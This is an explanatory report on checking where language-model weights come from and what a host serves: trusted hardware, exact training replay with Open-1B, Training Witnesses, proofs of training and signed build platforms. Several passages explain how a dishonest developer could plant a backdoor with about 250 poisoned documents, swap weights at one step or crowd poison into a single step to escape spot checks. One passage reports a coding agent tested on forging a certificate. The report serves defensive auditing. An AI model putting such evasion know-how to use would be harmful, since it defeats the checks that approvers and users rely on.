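| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion each |
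| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | Every generated token, the random choices and the stopping point |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
| Cost of proving | About 72 times prompt processing | 41 to 50 times computing the same tokens in Sable's own engine |

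For an approved open-weight release, Sable seems the better fit because the weights are not secret and the board can recompute the commitment itself. But the host must serve Sable's whole-number version of the model. On Qwen2.5-32B, this version's next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Solberg tested the software on a single graphics processor. A proof of more than 100 megabytes is practical for an occasional audit but not for every chat reply.

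Song proposes that hosts keep their existing floating-point software and prove that a random sample of the calculation is correct to within normal rounding error. This would keep honest hosts from failing the check. But at the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. The full prototype has so far proved replies only from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, though there have been smaller trials on larger models.

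### Trusted hardware for serving

A host could send its customers a log of the digest of each model it loaded. *Caleta*, a program for running models locally, produces a similar record after checking the model file's SHA-256 digest. Its developer, Fisa (2026), accepts that the record doesn't prove anything to a third party, because it is unsigned and written by the program under examination.

Trusted hardware adds a signature that the host can't forge in software. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, computes a digest of it and signs the digest with a key held in the chip. A customer who trusts the chip's manufacturer can then check that the expected program is running. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which this protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with a single request. Both slowdowns are far smaller than a factor of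 72, and the host can keep its ordinary floating-point software.

The measurement has to cover the model as well as the program. If it covered only vLLM, a server with the approved Whisper weights and one with newer weights would produce the same measurement. The measured program should therefore include the approved manifest and run the same start-up check as heron-server. The customer also needs evidence that the reply came from that program, such as a connection encrypted with a key that exists only inside the protected area.

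The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard released by the company OPAQUE in September 2026, uses trusted hardware to protect valuable weights that developers give customers to run on their own machines. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions for unlocking them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how a server obtains the decryption key.

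1. The server asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. Its main processor and, if the conditions require it, its graphics processor sign a statement that ties the challenge to the program's measurement and to a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and whether anyone has revoked them. The challenge shows that the statement is fresh.
4. If everything meets the conditions, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only this server can read it. If anything differs, it sends no key.

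This could serve as a promotion gate that an engineer can't bypass by editing a setting, because the weights are useless without the key. It could also help the developer enforce a withdrawn approval, since a server that restarted after the withdrawal would get no key. The standard offers less for models like heron-chat whose weights are already public, since anyone can download an unencrypted copy and run it without a key from the broker.

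OPAQUE reports that the exchange worked on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration tests much less, because it runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python program with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the logic of the protocol but not the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. A company that wants to rely on the standard has to test it again on its own hardware.

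A valid signature also doesn't prove that the chip made it, because an attacker who had extracted the chip's key could produce a valid one too. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE refers to that work but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The danger is greatest when the host is the suspect, because the host has physical access to the machine. Trusted hardware therefore provides good evidence when the threat is a careless host or a remote intruder, but weaker evidence when it is a determined host with a laboratory.

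## Retraining to the same bytes: the Open-1B run

Trusted hardware or a valid proof can show that a host runs the approved weights, but neither shows where the weights came from. An outsider can check the origin of ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing digests. The equivalent check for a model is to repeat the training run, but this normally fails even when everyone is honest, because the second run ends with slightly different weights. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model trained in a way that makes this comparison possible.

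### Why repeated runs differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers in single precision, a common 32-bit format:

(100,000,000 + 0.000001) − 100,000,000 = 0

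(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.000001 = 0.000001

Near 100 million, the numbers this format can store are 8 apart, so adding a millionth changes nothing and the subtraction then gives zero. If the subtraction comes first, the result is a millionth.

Training requires a great many long sums. A GPU divides each sum among many small processing units, and another type of GPU may divide it differently. Two runs on the same machine can also produce different results, because in the fastest version of some operations, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies from run to run.

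These differences start in the last digit and grow during training, because each step begins with the weights that the previous step produced. The two models may end up about equally good, but their digests will be completely different.

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) seek a stronger property they call bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different kinds of processor. Without it, an outsider would need the developer's type of hardware to check the results.

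### How Open-1B fixes the order

Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. The text came from four public collections, and two thirds of it was web pages from DCLM-Baseline. Gensyn released the whole dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step and a tool for replaying steps.

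All the model's arithmetic goes through RepOps, Gensyn's library of operations that give identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

| What normally varies | What Open-1B does |
|---|---|
| The order of additions within a sum | Uses one fixed order on all hardware |
| Whether a × b + c rounds once or twice | Always rounds twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple GPUs replace with zero and other processors keep | Replaces them with zero everywhere |
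| Random numbers, which differ between processors even with the same seed | Computes each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| Averages, which some processors compute by dividing and others by multiplying by a rounded reciprocal | Always multiplies by the same reciprocal |

For example, Apple's GPUs can't keep numbers near zero, so every other processor has to discard them too, even though it could keep them.

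Even with identical arithmetic, two runs that read the training text in different orders would produce different weights. Ordinary data-loading software gives each GPU its own shuffled share, so the order changes with the number of GPUs. Open-1B's loader first arranges the whole dataset into one numbered sequence of 4,097-token windows, using only the random seed (42) and the lists of files. It then assigns the windows to the GPUs in turn. Window 40 goes to GPU 40 when there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 0 when there are eight, but it belongs to the same training step in both cases.

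The GPUs also have to combine their results. In each step, every GPU computes a gradient, a list of suggested changes to the weights, and the cluster averages the 48 gradients. The order in which NVIDIA's standard communication software adds them depends on the cluster's layout. When Gensyn's engineers added the same gradients on a single device, the result differed from the standard software's by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change the digest.

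They therefore wrote their own version. The eight GPUs within each machine add their gradients in numerical order. The six machines then combine their sums in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. The first two pairs combine next, and the last pair joins at the end. A single computer can follow the same order without a network.

### Replaying a step

A checker with one computer can repeat the work of the whole cluster, one GPU's share at a time.

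1. Load a published checkpoint, which includes the weights and the position in the data sequence.
2. Process the text that GPU 0 received in that step and keep its gradient. Do the same for the other 47.
3. Add the gradients in the cluster's order.
4. Update the weights, compute the hash of the result and compare it with the published one.

A typical step covers 4.7 million tokens. One of Gensyn's machines, with eight H100s, processed about 40,000 tokens a second, so a single H100 should need around 16 minutes per step. Since the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, checking step 43,250 would presumably require starting from step 43,200 and running 50 steps, which would take about 13 hours. At the same speed, replaying the whole run on one H100 would take two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many people to check a few steps each until they have covered the run.

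The run itself provided some evidence that replay works. Engineering problems interrupted it several times, and Gensyn completed it in seven segments, restarting each time from the latest checkpoint. After each restart, the cluster repeated some steps it had already done, and the engineers used the hashes to check that the results matched. But the same company did this check on the same cluster, so it couldn't reveal a fault that appears only on another type of processor.

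### The cost in speed and quality

Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture with ordinary PyTorch for comparison. The table gives the number of tokens processed per second.

| Software | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

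The paper reports a slowdown of about five times, based on the 8-bit figures for six machines without hashing. But the released run computed a hash at every step, which took about six seconds each time, and with hashing included it was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The comparison also favors RepOps because its 8-bit arithmetic takes less compute than PyTorch's 16-bit arithmetic. With both at 16 bits, RepOps was 12 times slower on one machine and nearly 9 times slower on six. Gensyn plans to move the hashing onto the GPUs and expects that to remove nearly all of the time it adds.

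Gensyn chose 8-bit training to recover some of the lost speed, but this raised the model's training loss. After 400 billion tokens, the loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, or about 22% higher perplexity.

Open-1B is also a weak model for its size. On a standard set of ten tasks it scored 50.1, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 48.6 against 67.5, though it did better on one set of science questions (36.2 against 26.1). The main reason for the gap is probably that OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as much text. Gensyn says it trained Open-1B on less text because of the slow software and limited resources, so the gap is partly an indirect result of making the run repeatable.

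### Cheaper repeatability on one type of GPU

A developer that only wants to repeat runs on its own hardware can lose much less speed. Qiang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, report that large companies increasingly make their training runs repeatable as standard practice because it helps them find out why a run went wrong. Most of the slowdown comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, and mainly from its backward pass, which computes the gradients. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, the deterministic mode reduces the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

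The slowdown occurs because the GPU's processing units have to wait for one another. Suppose four units must each add a number to each of four totals. If all four start with total 1, three wait while the fourth adds its number. Qiang and colleagues stagger the work, so that unit 1 starts with total 1, unit 2 with total 2, and so on, and then each unit moves to the next total. No two units need the same total at once, but the order of additions to each total is still fixed. This and a related schedule made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA H800s.

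These figures are for one operation, so a whole training run would slow down less. Deterministic training on a single type of GPU seems practical for a large developer, but anyone checking an approved release would have to find the same GPUs and software versions, perhaps years later. Open-1B's method is slower but lets people check the run on a laptop.

Neither approach yet covers all of a chat model's training. Open-1B is a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Developers now do much of that later training by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores. An exact replay would have to reproduce every answer as well as every calculation. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a step in this direction with Qwen3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model. The program that writes the answers and the program that trains the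 model normally compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and the engineers made them agree bit for bit. They did this to make training more stable, and matching the two programs is not the same as replaying a finished run.

### A proprietary library and no outside replay

Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, which could mean that outsiders can't read the source code, or only that the licence restricts what they do with it. If they can't read it, the replay is much weaker evidence, because a fault or hidden instruction in the library would affect Gensyn's run and the checker's replay in the same way, and the hashes would still match. A malicious compiler that everyone shares would cause the same problem.

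A checker could compare a few RepOps results with ordinary PyTorch, which should agree apart from rounding. This would reveal a large discrepancy, but a small deliberate change could be indistinguishable from rounding error, as Liu and Tsai's edits to quantized models were. It would be better for another team to write its own version of the operations. That version wouldn't need to be fast, since it would replay only a few steps, but the team would need an exact description of the order in which RepOps does every sum. Until somebody does this, a match shows only that Gensyn's library gives the published result from the published inputs. An approval that relies on such a match should include the library's digest, and the organisation should keep a copy of the library in case Gensyn withdraws it.

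Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Gensyn's *Verde* presents RepOps as a way to check work by untrusted suppliers in a worldwide market for computing power. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a related business that includes a cryptocurrency token and a betting-style market app, in which AI models settle the bets and anyone can rerun their decisions. This commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the paper's results, which the company has made unusually easy to test. But nobody outside Gensyn seems to have published a replay of any part of the run, so the claim that replay works across different hardware still depends on Gensyn's own account.

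If an outsider repeated the whole run and got a different final hash, the two sides could quickly find the step where their runs diverged. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a method in which the developer and an auditor compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the disputed range until one step remains, which takes at most 17 comparisons for 80,957 steps. A third party then has to replay only that step to see who is right.

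### How much a spot check can find

A checker who can't afford a full replay can pick steps at random. Call a step false if the published starting point, data and code don't produce the published result. If a share f of the steps is false and the checker replays k of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks work just as well for a run of ten million steps if 1% of the steps are false. Like checks of random blocks in a quantized file, these checks are likely to miss false steps when there are only a few.

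| False steps in Open-1B's 80,957 | Chance that 300 random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 810 (1%) | 95% |
| 81 (0.1%) | 26% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

One false step can be enough for an attacker, because that step doesn't have to resemble training. A dishonest developer could keep honest records up to step 60,000, put a different set of weights in the record for step 60,001 and train honestly from there. All the other steps would replay perfectly. Comparing each published checkpoint with the next would probably expose a complete swap without any replay, since the weights normally change little in 100 steps. The comparison would be much less likely to expose a small edit to a few weights.

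An attacker could also add undisclosed text. Donaghy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Most of Open-1B's training steps contain 1,152 windows of text, so 250 short documents would fit into one step. It is less certain whether a backdoor planted so quickly would survive the rest of training.

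Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer who invented most of the published records, but poor at catching a careful attacker. Gensyn's plan to cover every step would solve this only if someone assigns the steps. If volunteers chose steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover all 80,957. The correct hashes are also public, so a volunteer could copy one and claim to have done the work. Each result should carry the signature of someone the approver has reason to trust, and important steps should have more than one checker.

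### OLMo 3, Marin and other open models

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to attempt a replay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can't replay the training of Kimi K3 or most other open-weight models, whatever software their developers used.

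OLMo 3 and Marin are among the exceptions. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in late 2025 with its training data, code and checkpoints from each stage. It presents the release as a complete record of the model's development that people can inspect and build on. The Marin project develops its models in public. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) announced Marin's largest model so far, Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens. Feuer wrote that all the information needed to reproduce it is on GitHub and Discord.

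"Reproduce" in this sense means training a similar model. Donaghy and colleagues include both projects among those whose recipes would give an outsider slightly different weights. This may understate Marin's reproducibility. Marin has trained models with Levanter, a library its developers describe as bitwise deterministic, meaning that the same configuration gives the same result even if the run stops and restarts. Someone with the same hardware might therefore be able to repeat a Marin run exactly. Open-1B's promise is still broader, because it covers different types of processor and comes with a hash for every step.

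The OLMo and Marin releases are more useful in other ways. Both projects have trained much larger and more capable models, and a reviewer can search their data for harmful or private text, which matters more for many approvals than reproducing the weights exactly. A reviewer can also train a smaller model on the same data to see whether it behaves similarly, but can't rule out that the developer added something to the data without disclosing it.

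Publishing more documents won't close this gap by itself. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that even publishing all 17 components of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, its most complete level, doesn't guarantee identical weights. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires less, only enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A replay needs exactly the same text in the same order, so an equivalent dataset isn't enough. Many developers can't publish their training data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work. If a court later ordered a developer to delete some of the training documents, nobody could replay the steps that used them.

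Model size also limits replay. Hatta considers a full replay of a trillion-parameter model unrealistic at 2026 prices and suggests starting with small specialised models and checking samples of larger runs. For the largest models, approvers will mostly have to rely on records they can check without a full replay, such as training logs, cryptographic proofs and statements from trusted hardware.

### What a matching replay proves

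If every step of a run replays correctly, the published code, data and settings produce the published weights. This rules out secretly added training text, undisclosed code changes and a swapped checkpoint. For most models, approvers can only rely on the developer's assurance that none of these occurred.

A replay doesn't show that the inputs were harmless or that anyone reviewed them. Open-1B's data consists of 332 million documents, too many for anyone to read. Gensyn relied mainly on the filtering already applied to the four collections and added only three simple filters of its own. If somebody had hidden backdoor instructions in one of the web pages, every replay would still match. Donaghy and colleagues accept that their method doesn't remove biases, though an auditor can use it to identify exactly which data they could have come from. If someone discovers a poisoned document later,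 they can also use the published order to find the step at which the model was trained on it.

Suppose the publisher of the fictitious heron-chat had trained it this way and the hospital's review board wanted to rely on a replay. The board would need an attestation that lists the digests of the training code, data manifest, settings and operations library as inputs, and the digest of the weights, 4be1…09d7, as the output. It should state which steps the checkers replayed and on what hardware, because "verified by replay" could mean 300 steps or all of them. Somebody would also have to confirm that the downloadable weights file contains the same numbers as the final checkpoint, since the training hash covers the cluster's own format. The board's review of the data and code would be a separate attestation that lists the same input digests. If the board had reviewed an earlier version of the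 dataset, the digests would differ, and the replay would prove where the weights came from but not connect them to anything the board reviewed.

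## Evidence of training without a full rerun: logs, proofs and trusted hardware

Gensyn's library made Open-1B's training 6.7 times slower than with ordinary software, and few developers will accept that slowdown so that outsiders can replay a run. A developer can instead produce evidence during training that a checker can later examine without repeating the work. Liu and Sharma (2026) describe such a system in *Training Witnesses* and tested it on language models with up to 2 billion parameters.

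### How Training Witnesses records a run

A training step takes the current weights, a batch of text and the state of the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The optimizer's state is mostly running averages of earlier gradients. The step produces new weights and a new state. On the same hardware, the same inputs should give the same outputs, so a program that has kept the inputs can run the step again and compare the outputs.

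Liu and Sharma's recording program runs on the developer's own machines during training. It starts a certificate with hashes of the initial weights and the code for a training step, and a one-time number that the program itself generates. The verifier allows only one attempt per number, so a developer who abandons a run can't reuse its number. The program then does the following at every step.

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch before the step.
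2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and state afterwards.
3. It derives a random number from everything recorded so far, which decides whether to replay the step. In the tests, it replayed 1% of steps.
4. If it replays the step, it compares the fingerprint of the weights and the whole optimizer state with the first result. It also writes one randomly chosen weight from each result into the certificate.
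5. It adds a hash of the previous record and signs the new one.

The random number comes after the fingerprints so that the developer can't find out in advance which steps will be replayed and train honestly only on those. Each signing key works for one record, and the program derives the next key from it by a calculation that nobody can reverse. A thief who stole the key at step 50,000 could forge later records but not rewrite earlier ones.

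A dishonest developer might also hide training text inside the code for the step, where it would never appear in a batch. To prevent this, the program extracts the compiled version of the step, which has no access to outside files or memory, and measures its size. Code containing a large collection of documents would be conspicuously big.

### A short fingerprint for billions of weights

Hashing all of Open-1B's weights took about six seconds per step. Liu and Sharma avoid this by multiplying each table of weights by a much smaller table of fixed random numbers and hashing the result, which they call a sketch.

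Suppose a row holds four weights, and the sketch multiplies each by 0.5 and adds up the results. Raising one weight by 0.1 changes the sketch by 0.05. To hide that edit, someone must lower the other weights by 0.1 in total, so at least two weights have to change. A real sketch keeps several such sums for each row, with different multipliers. If it keeps *l* sums, an edit that leaves all of them unchanged must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row.

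Edits that the sketch can't see therefore have to be spread out, which gives the randomly chosen weight in a replayed step a better chance of landing on one. Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of missing a false set of weights in one step is at most about

1 − *p* × *G* / *N*

where *p* is the share of steps replayed, *G* is the smallest number of weights that a hidden edit could alter, and *N* is the number of weights in the model. This guarantee is weak for small edits. If a row has 4,096 weights and the sketch keeps 41 sums, an edit to that row alone must alter 42 weights. In a model with a billion weights and 1% of steps replayed, the guaranteed chance of catching it is less than one in a billion.

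The evidence that the sketch detects small edits is therefore experimental. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million parameters and searched for changes that would alter its answers to chosen texts without disturbing the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model they plotted, even when they restricted the search to directions that would leave the sketch unchanged in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors presumably made those changes detectable, so an attacker who controlled the rounding more carefully might avoid detection.

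The released weights have stronger protection because the program records a hash of all of them when the developer publishes a checkpoint. Even a tiny edit made after training would fail the check.

### Searching the training data

The program makes two kinds of hash from each batch. An ordinary cryptographic hash fixes the batch as a whole. A rolling hash covers every run of *L* consecutive tokens, so that someone can later look for a particular passage. For tokens *t*₁ to *t*_L, it is

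(*t*₁ × *a*^(L−1) + *t*₂ × *a*^(L−2) + … + *t*_L) mod *q*

where *a* is a fixed number and *q* is a large prime. Moving along by one token means dropping the first term and adding a new last one, which makes it cheap to cover a whole batch.

An auditor who suspects that a developer trained on the questions of a public test can hash the questions and look for matches among the hashes of the training data, without seeing the rest of that data. Liu and Sharma's website stores the training data's hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes gives a false match but never misses a stored hash. A "not found" result is therefore reliable for that exact sequence of tokens, but it doesn't rule out a paraphrase, a translation, or a copy that the tokenizer splits differently because its spacing has changed.

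### Speed, memory and detection

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training with the recorder took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The recorder doesn't change the calculation, and in a short trial the training loss was identical with and without it. It performs best when a model is spread over several GPUs, because it can copy data while they wait for one another. Checking the certificate needs one ordinary processor core and a small amount of memory that doesn't grow with the length of the run.

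These measurements come from training on two H100 GPUs with 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of Open-1B's training text. The results are encouraging for academic models, but nobody has shown that the overhead stays this low on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

Liu and Sharma also tampered with the training data by adding, removing and replacing sequences. Their system caught nearly all attacks at least as large as published poisoning attacks, and the detection rates agreed with theory. However, they spread the altered sequences evenly through the run. If an attacker put one poisoned document into each of 250 steps, replaying 1% of steps would catch at least one false step about 92% of the time. If all 250 documents went into a single step, the chance would be 1%. Replaying more steps would improve detection but take more compute.

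### Open data and open weights

The certificate is useful to an outsider only in combination with other things that the developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | What the certificate lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and procedure | Which data went into the model, and that named test items did not |
| Weights only | That named test items did not go into the model |
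| Access over the internet only | Nothing about the model being served |

Someone with the weights can confirm that the certificate belongs to this model by computing the weights' sketch and hash and finding both in the certificate. A customer who only receives the model's replies can't do this check because they can't compute either value.

The certificate also covers only what happened after the recorded starting point. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model with the recorder running, the record shows which text the company added but nothing about the original training. The verifier needs the starting weights too, and has to decide whether to trust them.

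### The recorder on the developer's machine

The recording program replays steps on the developer's GPUs and signs the results, and the verifier never reruns any itself. A developer who could make the program sign invented records therefore wouldn't need to train the model honestly.

Liu and Sharma assume that this can't happen. The recorder's signing secrets are inside an obfuscated program, which is meant to be too tangled for anyone to extract them or change its behaviour. But the developer has the program and can study it indefinitely. The recorder also runs in the same Python process as the developer's code, which might alter the recorder while it works. The recorder checks for many such changes, and Liu and Sharma describe these checks as a best-effort defence.

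Liu and Sharma tested the software by giving a copy to Kimi K3, working as a coding agent, and asking it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is better than no test, but they did not commission a professional security audit, and a company with a valuable model to misrepresent could spend months on the problem and employ specialists. The design also allows a stronger version, in which a cryptographic proof replaces the obfuscated program, though Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for speed.

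### Proof-of-learning

The idea of replaying parts of a log dates from 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. The developer saves intermediate checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and compares each result with the next saved checkpoint. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that later work showed how to forge such logs with less computation than honest training requires. Saving full checkpoints often enough is also impractical for large models, a problem that Liu and Sharma's sketch is meant to solve.

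*SciCheck* is a current version of this approach for scientists who want colleagues to verify their results. The scientist hashes the checkpoints of each epoch (one pass through the data) and publishes a single root hash. A random draw, made only after the hash is published, decides which segments a second scientist will rerun. The second scientist reruns them on their own machine, so they don't have to trust a recorder supplied by the person being checked. However, they need the data and must allow for small numerical differences between machines.

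Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from statistics alone, such as the size and spread of the gradients at each step. This worked against crude tampering, but none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that copied a genuine run's statistics. Only rerunning segments exposed the fabrication, so a training log with plausible curves is poor evidence by itself.

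The tests used models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than Open-1B. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier first trains a reference model for comparison. The spot check itself took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer can also prove mathematically that each training step was correct. The method resembles FlashProve's, but the proof has to cover the gradients and the change to the weights as well as the model's output. Each step's proof ties a hash of the old weights to a hash of the new ones. The developer then merges these proofs in pairs, each time proving that both are valid, until one short proof covers the whole run. The verifier learns that the steps were correct without seeing the training text.

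Proving full training is still far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite zkDL, a 2025 system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters, 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma class their proposal as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

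Fine-tuning is easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs for LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin tables beside each large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. The proof has to cover changes to only those numbers, but it must also cover the computation that runs the text through the model.

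| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Increase in perplexity on English data | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Time to check the final proof | 181 milliseconds | 183 milliseconds |

Perplexity rises because the proof needs whole-number arithmetic and approximations of some functions. The final proof is between 4 and 6 megabytes. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, and proving them one after another at rank 8 would take about 14.6 hours. Doubling the text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raises the time per step to 40 seconds.

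These times are hard to compare with other results because the preprint's description of its experiments doesn't give the base model's name or size. They suggest that proving a modest fine-tuning run may be practical, but they don't show how large the model could be.

The system can also prove that the developer followed a data policy. Before training, the developer publishes a root hash covering every example and its source and licence. The proof then shows that each batch came from that collection and that, for instance, no more than 5% of an epoch was medical text. When Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, the proof failed at once. But the proof relies on the labels in the collection, so it will still verify if someone has marked a stolen document as freely licensed.

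### Records signed by the training platform

If the developer's own records aren't trustworthy enough, someone else can run the training and sign the record. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does this. The developer uploads a dataset, an untrained or existing model and settings such as the number of epochs. The platform then handles the job in four stages.

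1. It runs the training in an isolated container, using a workflow that its operators have approved.
2. It computes SHA-256 digests of the dataset, the original model, the trained model, the logs and the test results.
3. It signs an in-toto attestation that links the inputs to the outputs.
4. It writes and signs an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into the model in a standard format that other programs can read.

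Anyone can check the signatures with the platform's public key and compare a downloaded model with its digest. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The tests used small models on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Hashing the files of a large language model would take longer, but still very little time compared with training it.

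The main drawback is that developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. For now they can train only models for classification and regression (sorting examples into categories or predicting a number) with Google's TensorFlow software. The platform is a poor fit for a laboratory developing a new language model, because the laboratory changes its training code constantly and would also have to hand its data and weights to another organisation. It would suit routine training much better, such as a hospital adapting an approved model by a fixed recipe, once the platform's operators add support for it.

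Vandendriessche and colleagues call AIBoMGen a proof of concept and list its weaknesses. All records depend on one signing key. An intruder who escaped from a training container could tamper with the process, and the platform doesn't detect poisoned data in a valid format. The platform scans its containers for known flaws with Trivy, and a compromised copy of Trivy was used to steal LiteLLM's publishing token. Nothing suggests that the compromise affected AIBoMGen, but anyone who trusts the platform's signature also relies on the software that the platform runs.

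### Records signed by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware could let a developer keep its own machines and code and still produce a record that it can't easily forge. The processor's signed statement would have to identify the training program and include digests of the data and the finished weights.

Vandendriessche and colleagues describe several research systems that work roughly like this. Atlas uses an Intel technology for isolating programs and logs each training step in a public ledger. AICert uses a security chip that measures the software a machine starts with, and ties the training settings, dataset hashes and final weights to those measurements. AICert supports only fine-tuning in a prepared container, so it restricts developers almost as much as AIBoMGen does.

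Akgül and colleagues found that trusted hardware added 3% to 6% to the running time in one arrangement. The protected area held only a small part of the system, the program that chooses the batches and enforces the settings. Gradients and other intermediate numbers stayed outside, and the training itself was verified with a mathematical proof. The figure therefore covers only the time added by controlling the inputs, and training a whole model inside trusted hardware could add more.

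### Who must still be trusted

Cesarano and Monperrus object that an attestation only moves trust from the artifact to whoever attests. Open-1B is an exception, but for most models the objection is hard to answer, because retraining them on clean machines can't expose tampering by an attacker who has taken over the training cluster. The weights would differ even without tampering.

The methods differ in whom or what the approver has to trust.

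| Method | What the approver must trust | How a false record could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay, as with Open-1B | The library that does the arithmetic | A hidden fault affects the original run and the replay alike |
| *SciCheck* | The scientist who reruns the segments | The verifier colludes, or the false segments escape the draw |
| Training Witnesses | The recorder on the developer's machine | Someone makes it sign invented steps, or the false steps escape replay |
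| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its software | A flaw lets an invalid proof pass |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator, software and key | The operator or an intruder signs a false record |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the measured program | Someone extracts the chip's key or exploits the program |

The objection applies to AIBoMGen. Its signature is only as trustworthy as the platform, and an intruder there could certify any model. The platform still makes deception harder, because a developer who wants to deceive an approver would need a second organisation's help or have to break into it. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency, which would at least have no model of its own to sell, could back such a platform.

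Training Witnesses runs its trusted recorder on the machines of the developer being checked, so a dishonest developer could attack it, as could an intruder who controlled the cluster. The system is therefore most convincing as a safeguard against people who would exaggerate or cut corners but wouldn't break the recorder, which may describe most researchers submitting results to a leaderboard. It is less suited to a release where a lot of money depends on the outcome of the check. Running the recorder inside trusted hardware should make it much harder to attack, although Liu and Sharma haven't tested this.

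Zero-knowledge proofs provide the best answer to Cesarano and Monperrus. Someone who took over the cluster could stop or delete the proof, but couldn't prove a false step without breaking the mathematics or finding a flaw in the software. These proofs also move trust elsewhere, but to mathematics and software that outsiders can inspect, whereas outsiders can't go back and watch a cluster that has finished training.

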